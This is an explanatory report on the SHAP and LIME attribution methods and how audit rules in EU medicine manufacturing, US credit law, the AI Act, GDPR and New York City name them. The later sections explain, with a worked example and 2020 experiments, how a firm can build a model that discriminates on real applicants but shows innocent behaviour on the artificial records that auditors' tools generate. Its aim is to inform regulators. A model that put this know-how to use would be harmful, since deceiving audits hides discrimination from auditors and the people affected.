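# Writing Attribution Methods such as SHAP and LIME into AI Audit Law When the Methods Can Be Manipulated

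## How SHAP and LIME score a model's features, and what audits use the scores for

An attribution method scores how much each input feature contributed to a machine-learning model's output. When a bank's model turns down a loan application, for example, an attribution method might assign most of the refusal to the applicant's low income and a little to a short employment record. SHAP and LIME are two of the most prominent attribution methods. Both are post-hoc, meaning that people apply them to a finished model, usually one too complex to read directly, unlike a short decision tree. Both are also local, meaning that each run explains one decision. To describe the whole model, analysts average the scores over many cases.

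The methods are common in regulated industries. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of the firms using AI used an explainability method and that 64% used SHAP. TreeSHAP, a variant of SHAP, computes exact scores quickly for models made of decision trees. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) describes it as "close to a default choice" in fraud detection and as a source of the evidence that auditors require.

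### What an auditor wants from the scores

In an audit, an auditor examines a firm's model, and a regulator writes the rule that the audit serves and acts on the result. The audited firm may gain from a clean report. The auditor and the regulator want to use an attribution method to learn whether the model relies on a feature it should not use.

Audits use the scores to check whether a model relies on a feature it should not use. Sometimes law or policy rules the feature out, as with race in a bail decision or gender in a credit decision. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes detecting such discrimination as one of the primary uses of these explanations. In other cases the feature predicts the label only by an accident of the data. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, examines a classifier that sorted online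 posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on examples held out from training. LIME's scores revealed a problem that the accuracy figure did not, which was that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" that come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

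More recently, *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) applied SHAP to the words of clinical notes that a model used to predict next-day discharge. The researchers flagged a word if its average score was among the highest and it was on a list of discharge-related terms, such as "home" or "tomorrow". They then blanked out the flagged words and trained an otherwise identical model on the edited notes.

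In both cases the people who computed the scores wanted to find the fault. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this a cooperative context. In an adversarial context, the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. Their example is a bank that refuses a loan to a customer who wants to contest the refusal as discriminatory. The bank must explain itself but has no incentive to reveal anything the customer could use against it. An external examiner may step in on the customer's behalf, but the explanation still typically comes from the party that created the system. An audit of a firm with something to lose is also adversarial. The successes above carry over to it only in part, because neither group of researchers had any reason to defeat the method.

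An evaluation can still rely heavily on these scores. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares the reasons a large language model gives for its credit judgments with SHAP scores for the same judgments, and treats disagreement as a warning sign. This comparison uses SHAP as the standard, and whether that is sound depends on where the scores come from.

### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain one case, the program makes many altered copies of it, runs the model on every copy, gives more weight to the copies that lie closer to the original, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's coefficients are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues write the task as a minimisation:

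ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², summed over all altered copies z

Here x is the case to explain and ξ(x) is its explanation. The function f is the model under audit, and f(z) is its output on the copy z, typically a probability. G is a family of simple models, usually linear ones, and g is one of them. The input to g is z′, a string of ones and zeros with a 1 for each of the original's features that the copy keeps and a 0 for each that it has lost. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as the distance between z and x grows. L is a weighted sum of squared errors, which is small when g's outputs are close to f's near x. Ω(g) penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of features with a non-zero coefficient, so that a person can read the result. With 5,000 copies, a laptop took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a model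 made of 1,000 decision trees.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes LIME's default procedure for making the copies when the data is in rows and columns. LIME divides the range of each numeric feature into bins, four by default. For each copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature separately, then draws a value from inside that bin. Because the draws are independent, a copy can combine an age of 22 with thirty years of employment.

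The same paper shows mathematically that, with enough copies, a feature the model never uses gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise, and that a linear model's scores are proportional to its coefficients. But for models that divide the data into boxes, as decision trees do, Garreau and von Luxburg found artefacts that can mislead a reader even without any tampering.

### How SHAP works

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a formula from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among players who contribute unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. The score of feature i is

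φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every group S of features that leaves out i

F is the set of all features, and |F| and |S| are the numbers of features in F and in the group S. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The quantity v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S have the applicant's own values and the rest count as missing. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the group. The first bracket is the weight given to that change. It is the share of all possible orders of revealing the applicant's features, one at a time, in which the features in S come first and i comes next. The score is the average change in output from adding feature i, taken over all orders.

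Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only this formula has all three of these properties: the scores and a baseline add up to the model's output; a missing feature scores zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score does not fall. This uniqueness is a large part of SHAP's appeal to people who need defensible numbers. But the theorem covers only how to divide a given v among the features.

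To calculate v, someone has to decide what "missing" means, since most models cannot accept a blank. Usually, as the documentation of the SHAP software library describes, the missing feature is replaced with the values it takes in a background sample, a set of records that the user supplies. If the sample is a row of zeros, the missing feature is set to zero. For small problems the sample can be the whole training set, and for larger ones the documentation suggests a single reference value or a statistical summary of the data.

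This approximates Lundberg and Lee's definition, in which v(S) is the model's average output over records that share the applicant's values for the features in S. The common shortcut assumes that features are independent and fills in the features outside S from the background sample, whether or not the resulting record resembles a real person.

The number of groups doubles with each added feature, from eight for three features to more than a billion for thirty. The general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, therefore runs the model on a selection of groups and estimates the scores with a weighted regression. LIME uses the same kind of regression, but Kernel SHAP drops the complexity penalty and uses weights that yield Shapley values.

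Both methods analyze a model largely by running it on software-generated inputs. Many of these are off-distribution, meaning unlike any the model receives in real use, such as a record that mixes values from two people. Slack and colleagues showed this difference with COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants in Florida. They altered the records the way LIME does, pooled them with the originals and reduced the data to two dimensions. Even then, the altered records were spread very differently from the real ones.

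### A worked example with three fields

Suppose a lender records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant. A is a protected attribute, such as membership of an ethnic group. I is the income band, 1 for high and 0 for low, and is independent of A. T is a third field that equals 1 exactly when A and I differ. The four possible kinds of applicant, written as (A, I, T), are (0,0,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), and they are equally common. The lender's model approves an applicant when A = 1 and ignores the other two fields, so it plainly discriminates on the protected attribute.

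The model approves the applicant (1,1,0), so its output is 1. The background sample contains each of the four kinds of applicant once. For every group of fields, SHAP keeps the applicant's values for that group, fills in the other fields from each background record in turn, and averages the model's four outputs.

| Fields kept from the applicant | Average output, v(S) | Impossible records among the four |
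|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0 |
| I | 0.5 | 2 |
| T | 0.5 | 2 |
| I and T | 0.5 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 2 |
| A and I | 1 | 2 |
| A and T | 1 | 2 |
| all three | 1 | 0 |

When A comes from the background sample, half of the records have A = 1 and the average is 0.5. When it comes from the applicant, the average is 1.

SHAP scores A by comparing each group that lacks it with the same group after A is added. There are four such groups: the empty group, I alone, T alone, and I with T. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Adding A raises the output by 0.5 each time, and the weights sum to 1, so A scores 0.5. Adding I or T to any group leaves the output unchanged, so each scores 0. The scores total 0.5, which is the applicant's output of 1 minus the average output of 0.5, and all of it is assigned to A, so SHAP has reported the discrimination correctly.

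LIME would also attribute the output to A alone. The model outputs 1 on exactly those copies that keep A = 1, so a linear fit without a penalty gives A a coefficient of 1 and the other features 0. This coefficient differs in size from A's SHAP score because LIME compares an unchanged A with a changed one, whereas SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant.

The last column of the table shows that 12 of the 32 records used in the calculation match no real applicant. For instance, when SHAP keeps I = 1 and T = 0 and draws A = 0, it runs the model on (0,1,0), although an applicant with A = 0 and I = 1 always has T = 1. These records do no harm here because the model applies the same rule to them as to everyone else, but the formula does not guarantee this. A firm could build a model that matches this one on every real applicant but gets different scores because its outputs differ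 on the impossible records.

One way to try to avoid this problem is to go back to the original definition and average only over real applicants who share the known values. In this example, anyone with I = 1 and T = 0 must have A = 1, so v for the group of I and T rises from 0.5 to 1. The formula then gives A a score of 1/3, and I and T a score of 1/12 each. I and T receive credit because together they reveal A, even though the model never reads them. Two calculations that are both called SHAP therefore give different scores for the same honest model with three fields.

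### Faithful explanations and two kinds of rule

An explanation is faithful if it names the features the model uses in practice. The first SHAP report on the lender, with 0.5 for A and nothing for the others, is faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues hold LIME to a somewhat different standard, local faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. They also suggest measuring this fit and showing it to the user. But the fit is measured on the altered copies, which describe no real applicants, so a close fit does not establish which features decide real applications.

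A regulator who wants faithful reports can draft the duty in two ways. A method rule specifies the technique that the firm or its auditor must use, for example, "The firm shall submit SHAP scores for every input feature of its lending model." A property rule specifies what someone must show about the model but leaves the technique open, for example, "The firm shall show that its lending model does not rely on a protected attribute when it decides real applications."

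Some official texts name SHAP. Guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, comes closer to specifying a property that any explanation method should have. *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* tells organisations that many techniques exist for explaining opaque models, and that the ones they use should give "a reliable and accurate representation of the system's behaviour".

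The lender in the example could comply with the sample method rule immediately by filing the scores 0.5, 0 and 0, because the rule as drafted requires nothing more. The regulator would need to add a clause specifying which scores are acceptable. No technique would let the lender truthfully comply with the property rule, because its model's decisions depend only on A.

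## Which laws and official guidance name an explanation method

The EU's draft rules on AI in medicine manufacturing come closest to the sample method rule above. They name SHAP and LIME among the techniques firms should use, with qualifications that leave room for others. An earlier paper from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommends the same two methods. Neither text makes SHAP or LIME the only accepted evidence that a model relies on proper features. US credit rules, the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation, and New York City's law on hiring software don't either. A named method can still become hard to avoid, depending on the kind of text that names it and who enforces it.

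### Clause 8.1 of the draft annex on medicine manufacturing

Medicine makers in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), and inspectors visit their factories to check. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a new part of its GMP guidelines covering AI. According to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*, a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) developed the text with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which medicines inspectorates coordinate their standards.

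PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* applies to models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as one that accepts or rejects finished products. It covers only static models, which do not keep learning in use, and only if they always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, firms should not use generative AI for these tasks.

Under the first sentence of clause 8.1, a firm's systems should record which features in the test data contributed to a particular decision, such as a rejection. This is close to a property rule. Under the second sentence, firms "should" use methods "like feature attribution (e.g. SHAP values or LIME)", or heat maps and similar visual aids, to show which factors mattered most, "where applicable". Clause 8.2 then makes reviewing these features part of approving test results, to ensure that the model bases its decisions on "relevant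 and appropriate features".

In the second sentence, "where applicable" allows for models that the techniques do not suit, "like" and "e.g." make SHAP and LIME examples, and "should" is weaker than "must". A firm that used another method to identify the contributing features, and could explain why, would have a good case that it had followed the clause.

The two clauses have a sound purpose. Suppose a model that inspects photographs of tablets has learned to reject those taken under one production line's dim lamp, because that line happened to produce most of the cracked tablets in the training data. Its accuracy on similar photographs could still be excellent. A reviewer who knew that the lamp drove the rejections would refuse to approve the model, but the reviewer would know this only if the report mentioned it.

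Section 8 of the draft does not require anyone to check that the report is true. The draft's rules on model accuracy are much stricter. A firm must choose its performance metrics and set pass marks before testing begins. It must also keep the test data away from the developers and log who has opened it. Where staff cannot be kept apart, anyone who may have seen the test data can work on training the model only alongside a colleague who has not. The draft requires no metric, pass mark or separation of staff for attribution scores. It also lets the firm choose SHAP's background sample, although the scores depend on it.

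Clause 8.1 is also in tension with the draft's treatment of artificial data. Clause 5.1 calls for test data that represent the model's intended use, and clause 5.6 discourages firms from generating test data and asks them to justify fully any they do generate. SHAP and LIME rely on generated records, but they use them to explain the model rather than to measure its accuracy, so the clauses do not contradict each other outright. Even so, a model may treat artificial records differently from real ones, which is a reason to distrust them in explanations as well as in accuracy tests.

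A review of individual explanations can also miss a fault that shows up only across many cases. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance adviser Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company's tool for classifying deviations (departures from normal manufacturing procedure). Each classification looked plausible, and quality staff approved it. When Bhandari's team compared several months of the tool's real outputs by site, they found that it had never classified a deviation at one packaging site as high-risk. The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile", so it scored events low when those words were missing.

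### How the two names got into the draft

SHAP and LIME had already appeared in EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle*, finalised in September 2024, ten months before the draft annex. The annex's glossary entries for both methods match the paper's word for word. The paper covers medicines from discovery to monitoring after sale and, as IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026) points out, is not specific to manufacturing.

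The surrounding advice was not carried over. In the paper, EMA prefers transparent models, which a person can read directly. It accepts a black-box model, whose workings people cannot easily read, if the developer substantiates that transparent models perform poorly or lack robustness. It still expects a general rationale for the model, details of its architecture and training, test results and a plan for managing the risks of opacity. EMA then says developers should use explanation methods "whenever possible", including "SHAP and/or LIME analyses", both for the model as a whole and for individual outputs while it is in use.

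In the paper, attribution scores are a fallback for developers who have first justified using an opaque model. The draft annex doesn't require that justification, so a manufacturer can choose an opaque model without showing that a readable one would fail, and then supply SHAP scores to explain it. This difference matters more than the one between "such as" and "e.g.", because a readable model lets an inspector check directly which features enter the decision.

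The two texts also differ in when they call for scores. Clause 8.1 applies during testing, whereas EMA's paper extends to individual outputs in deployment. Scores from testing describe the model on the test data, so an inspector who relies on them later has to assume that the firm still runs the same model on similar inputs. Other clauses of the annex support that assumption by requiring firms to control changes to the model and monitor drift in its inputs.

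### What the consultation has changed so far

The annex is not yet in force. In February, EMA (2026) reported that the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments and that it expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. By June, EMA had moved the expected date to "publication early 2027" (*Final Minutes*, 2026). On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft whose wording might change.

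The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, a body of professionals in medicine manufacturing, recommended that the annex contain only "WHAT regulators want to see" and avoid describing how firms should achieve it (ISPE, 2025). It argued that fixed techniques could discourage the use of better ones and force regulators to update the text sooner. ISPE applied this principle repeatedly, asking the drafters to cut detail on acceptance criteria, test-data independence and human review. One would expect industry to have objected to clause 8.1 on the same grounds, because it prescribes a technique.

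ISPE did not comment on lines 125 to 133 of the draft, which contain clauses 8.1 and 8.2. Its line-by-line table skips from line 124 to line 135. Its closest remark was on the glossary, where it suggested that the drafters might mention deep learning in the section on explainability. ISPE may have accepted the clause or thought its general comment covered it, but the submission gives no grounds for saying that it opposed SHAP and LIME by name.

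Still, another of ISPE's objections, made about clause 4.1, applies well to clause 8.1. Clause 4.1 lists accuracy, sensitivity and several other metrics as examples for models that classify products, and states that firms may use others. ISPE still asked for the examples to be removed, because even an example "may be perceived as prescriptive". Clause 8.1 has no such statement about other options, so readers are more likely to take its examples as an instruction.

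EMA has since focused on other questions. It held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 because, as GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* explains, it was reassessing the exclusion of generative AI from critical tasks. The agency wanted expert input on model evaluation and transparency, among other subjects. But EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists six topics for the open day, from adaptive models to cybersecurity, and none has explainability in its title.

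Admitting generative AI would change what clause 8.1 requires. SHAP's formula assumes that the model gives one set output for each record, but a generative model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The scores would then vary between runs unless the firm averaged many answers or held the randomness constant, and the current clause provides for neither.

### A safe harbour in US credit law

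American lenders have had to explain automated refusals for decades, under rules that describe explanation methods without requiring any of them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles an applicant whom a lender turns down to a statement of the specific principal reasons. The official commentary effectively requires that explanation to be faithful. If the lender used a credit scoring system, the reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

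According to the commentary, the regulation does not require any one method of selecting the reasons, but two are described as acceptable. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons. Any other method that produces "substantially similar" results is also acceptable. Because the Act protects lenders who follow an official interpretation in good faith, these methods amount to a safe harbour that lenders can use without fear of liability.

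The choice of comparison group can change the answer. Suppose a scorecard adds points for income and length of employment, and 65 points are enough for a loan. An applicant has 30 points for income and 10 for employment.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 50 | 20 | 38 | 8 |
| Employment | 10 | 25 | 15 | 28 | 18 |

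Compared with all applicants, this person's main problem is income. Compared with those who narrowly passed, it is employment. The commentary accepts either answer.

SHAP would produce the same figures, but negative. On a scorecard that adds points, SHAP scores income as the applicant's income points minus the average income points in the background sample, because including income changes the output by that amount whatever else the calculation already includes. With all applicants as the background sample, income scores 30 − 50 = −20. With those just above the pass mark, it scores 30 − 38 = −8. Although the commentary never mentions SHAP, a lender with such a scorecard could therefore defend using it under the "substantially similar" clause.

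That defence is weaker for complex models. The two methods in the commentary require each factor to have its own points. In a model made of a thousand decision trees, the effect of income may depend on employment, debt and age, and the lender has no separate income score to compare with an average. SHAP can supply one, but there is no official calculation for its results to resemble.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administered Regulation B's rules for most lenders, said in Circular 2022-03 that a lender cannot excuse vague or missing reasons by arguing that its algorithm is too complex to understand. In a footnote, the bureau warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must still be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

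That footnote requires the check that clause 8.1 of the draft annex omits. A lender cannot satisfy it merely by running a well-known method and must show that the results are accurate. The footnote does not explain how to validate them, and its legal weight is limited because a circular is guidance, which new leadership can discard without the full process for changing a regulation. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone drafting a rule should confirm a circular's current status before relying on it. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B and does not depend on the circular.

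### European duties to explain

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include, where applicable, information about the system's ability to explain its output. Article 86 gives people significantly and adversely affected by a high-risk system's output a right to an explanation from the deployer. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

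Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 names a technique, so a firm might use attribution scores to try to comply with either. A provider could build SHAP into its product and cite it under Article 13. A bank using the product could then copy the three highest scores into a letter under Article 86. If the scores were false, the bank might pass them on in good faith, since the provider controls the model and the bank may have no way to check them.

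An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A&O Shearman had reported during the negotiations that Parliament and the Council both favoured these dates, and Parliament adopted its text on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so a drafter should check its date separately.

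The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated system had assessed her credit as insufficient. She asked how the assessment worked.

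The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because a customer could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have changed the result. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

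The word "actually" makes this a property rule. Scores that are wrong about what the model used would not describe the principles actually applied, however well known the method. Even accurate SHAP scores may not provide the kind of answer the Court suggested, because each score is an average, and a customer cannot tell from it alone what change would have reversed the refusal.

The Court's suggestion would not remove the risk of manipulation either. To find out what would have happened with different data, someone has to change a value and rerun the model, and the changed record may not match any real person. In the three-field example above, changing only the protected attribute turns the real applicant (1,1,0) into (0,1,0), one of the impossible records. A firm that had prepared its model for such records could rig this answer too.

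### New York City's fixed metric

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers in the city from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The city's implementing rules, which are binding and which it has enforced since July 2023, specify what the auditor must calculate.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each category of sex and of race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the rates are 0.40 and 0.30, and the ratio for women is 0.75. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor instead uses the share of each category that scores above the median.

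The impact ratio is an outcome metric that shows how often a tool favours each group, but not which features led to the result. A low ratio could come from the tool using sex directly, from its use of a feature correlated with sex, or from a real difference in a qualification the job requires. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

But in the earlier example, the impact ratio is harder to manipulate than SHAP. The lender approved everyone with A = 1 and nobody else, so the disadvantaged group's impact ratio is zero. The lender cannot improve this ratio by changing how its model treats impossible records, because it is calculated from decisions about real applicants. It would have to change those decisions or falsify the data. Regulators who want a fixed method can therefore choose one that is harder to manipulate than an attribution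 method, if they are content to learn about outcomes and not reasons.

### Technical standards

A technical standard can also give a method legal weight. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider may use another approach, but then it has to prove compliance without the presumption. If a harmonised standard on transparency recommended SHAP, many firms would use it for that reason alone.

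The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting the AI Act standards in December 2025, when ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported a new delivery calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) describes CEN and CENELEC measures from October that allow a draft to be published without the usual formal vote if the vote at the public enquiry stage is positive. The enquiry may therefore be the last good opportunity for objectors to get a named method removed from a draft.

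Existing standards outside that programme treat explanation methods in two ways. The technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes explanation approaches and methods and gives guidance on when they apply, which need not mean favouring one technique. BS/AAMI 34971:2023, a standard on risk management for machine learning in medical devices, instead addresses what an explanation should contain. According to the *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* from the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the standard emphasises that explainability should, where possible, include feature weightings. For example, a model that uses body mass index, cholesterol and blood pressure should show how much weight it gives to each.

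A requirement for feature weightings favours attribution methods even if it names none, because these methods produce weightings. Deleting "SHAP" from a rule but keeping "a score for each feature" therefore changes less than it seems to. *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2022) partly avoids this problem by putting algorithmic techniques and supplementary models in their own annexes, separate from the tasks that organisations should carry out.

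### How an example becomes an expectation

These routes into law differ in what happens to a firm that prefers another method.

| Route | Example | Position of a firm that prefers another method |
|---|---|---|
| Binding text | Impact ratio under Local Law 144 | Must still report the required figure, and can add its own |
| Safe harbour | Score comparisons in Regulation B's commentary | May use it, but must defend the results if someone challenges them |
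| Technical standard | A future harmonised standard under the AI Act | May use it, but loses the presumption of conformity |
| Guidance | Annex 22, once adopted | May use it, but should expect to justify it to an inspector |
| Example after "such as" | SHAP and LIME in EMA's 2024 paper | Free to use it, with some explanation |
| Inspectors' habit | SHAP, if inspectors come to expect it | Free in law, but may face questions at each inspection |

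A method can move between these rows without any change to the text. Annex 22 will be part of what the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* calls the GMP guidelines. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, notes that binding duties come from EU legislation and that these guidelines interpret them. In practice, whether a factory receives a finding depends on the inspector's view of good practice. Inspectors wrote the draft, and EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) provides for training on the new annex between 2026 and 2028. If the trainers use SHAP reports as their model of compliance, inspectors may come to expect them.

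Some commentators treat the example as an obligation, leaving out the draft's qualifiers "where applicable" and "e.g." Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, lists "SHAP/LIME explainability" among the draft's validation-style requirements. Scilife, which sells quality-management software, includes feature attribution among the requirements it calls unusually specific for a GMP annex.

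Trade associations added to the pressure at the February 2026 meeting where EMA reported the 1,300 comments. They asked for templates, checklists or examples of the evidence they should provide, but also for more flexibility on AI in manufacturing. The regulators replied that very detailed rules might not be feasible because many issues depend on context. A quality manager preparing for an inspection has good reason to want a checklist. SHAP is free, widely used and named in the draft, while any other technique will need a written justification.

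## Models built so that SHAP and LIME report the wrong features

SHAP and LIME scores are based mainly on a model's outputs for artificial records, but only its outputs for real records affect people. If a firm builds a model that discriminates on real records but not on artificial ones, the scores will mostly reflect the outputs that don't discriminate.

SHAP and LIME report the wrong features for these models because they measure behavior on artificial records, which the models are built to treat differently from real ones. SHAP's formula still divides the model's output among the features as Lundberg and Lee proved it should, but the outputs it uses come from the artificial records. Drawing more of these records only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

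SHAP and LIME can report the wrong features for such a model even when the person running them is careful and honest. Slack and colleagues assume that customers and regulators query the model with the firm's permission and compute the scores themselves. An independent auditor with an unmodified copy of SHAP would get the same false report.

### The three-field lender, altered

The lender in the earlier example records a protected attribute A, an income band I and a field T that equals 1 exactly when A and I differ. Only four of the eight possible records therefore describe real applicants. The lender's first model approved everyone with A = 1, and SHAP correctly gave A the whole score of 0.5 for the applicant with A = 1, I = 1 and T = 0.

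Suppose the lender replaces that model with one that follows A on the four real records and I on the four impossible ones. Every real applicant gets the same decision as before. The background sample is also unchanged, but half the averages SHAP uses are different.

| Fields kept from the applicant | v(S), first model | v(S), altered model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| I | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| T | 0.5 | 0.5 |
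| I and T | 0.5 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0.75 |
| A and I | 1 | 1 |
| A and T | 1 | 0.5 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

The row for I and T shows how the deception works. Half the records averaged in that row are (0,1,0), which matches no real applicant. The first model refused that record, which revealed its reliance on A. The altered model approves it because I = 1, so the average is already 1 before SHAP adds A, and adding A doesn't change it.

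Adding A now raises the average by 0.25 when no other field is known, by 0.25 when I is known, and by 0 in the other two cases. With the weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, A scores 0.125. The same calculation gives I a score of 0.375 and T 0. The scores still add up to 0.5, as SHAP requires, but income now looks three times as important as the protected attribute that decides every real application.

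LIME can do even worse here. The three records that differ from (1,1,0) in a single field are all impossible, and the altered model's output changes only for the one in which I changes. If LIME gave nearly all its weight to these closest records, it would score A at about 0 and I at about 1.

The deception works less well for some applicants. The applicant (0,1,1) has a high income and is refused. The SHAP scores must add up to −0.5, and a high income cannot explain a refusal under either of the model's rules. SHAP gives A −0.375, I +0.125 and T −0.25, so the protected attribute still ranks first. The lender hides its use of A only from an auditor who looks at applicants for whom A and I favor the same decision.

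### The experiments of 2020

Slack and colleagues showed that the same idea works on real data. For each of three datasets, they started with a classifier that used only one sensitive feature. The feature was race for COMPAS (6,172 criminal defendants), the racial make-up of the community for Communities and Crime (1,994 American communities), and sex for German Credit (1,000 loan applicants).

They then built an altered model that used this classifier on records it labeled real and an innocent classifier on records it labeled artificial. The innocent classifier relied on a decoy, a feature meant to receive high attribution scores. For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the decoy was an invented feature unrelated to race. For German Credit, it was an existing field, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

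With one decoy feature, LIME ranked the decoy first for 100% of the test cases in COMPAS, 100% in Communities and Crime, and 91% in German Credit. For one COMPAS defendant, the score for race fell from −0.42 to 0 in magnitude, while the decoy's rose from 0 to 0.42. The attack was slightly less effective against SHAP, which no longer ranked the sensitive feature first in 84% of COMPAS cases, 100% of Communities and Crime cases, and 85% of German Credit cases.

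In a second version, the innocent classifier used two decoys and gave a positive result when exactly one of them was present. LIME still ranked the decoys in the top two places for nearly every case, but SHAP ranked a feature other than race first in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases.

Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP scores add up to a fixed total, which spreads the credit when no single feature is the most informative. Suppose the total is 0.5 and race gets 0.2 because the altered model misclassifies some of SHAP's artificial records as real and uses race to make predictions for them. A single decoy feature would get the remaining 0.3 and rank first. With two decoys, each would get 0.15, because neither is informative without the other, and race would rank first.

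Deceiving SHAP also changed some of the decisions made on real cases. The models built against LIME made the same decisions as the original classifier on every real test case, but those built against SHAP matched it on only 91% of cases in COMPAS, 80% in German Credit and 75% in Communities and Crime. A mismatch can occur only when the altered model mistakes a real record for an artificial one and applies the innocent rule to it, so this happened to at least a quarter of the communities. A firm using such a model to discriminate would therefore have applied the innocent rule to many real people.

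One likely reason for the difference is that SHAP's artificial records are harder to recognise. In these experiments, LIME added random noise to every value, whereas SHAP kept some real values. Slack and colleagues also varied how well the altered model recognised artificial records, measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. LIME worked until the score reached about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually, and the model hid race from it completely only when recognition was very accurate.

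On COMPAS, the deception worked with different weightings of LIME's copies and different sizes of SHAP's background sample, and a background sample of zeros made it stronger. Switching to the other method sometimes helped. Models built to manipulate LIME's results failed to manipulate SHAP's, and models built to manipulate SHAP's results had mixed success with LIME's. A deceptive firm therefore benefits from knowing in advance which method the auditor will use, and it can learn this from a rule that names the method.

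Each of these experiments began with a classifier that used only race or sex. Discrimination this blatant is easy to find in other ways. The original classifiers gave one group none of the favourable outcomes, so an impact ratio like New York City's would have been zero. The results show that attribution scores can miss even extreme discrimination. Slack and colleagues did not test a model that uses race as one factor among twenty, so their results are weaker evidence about such models.

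### What later re-runs found

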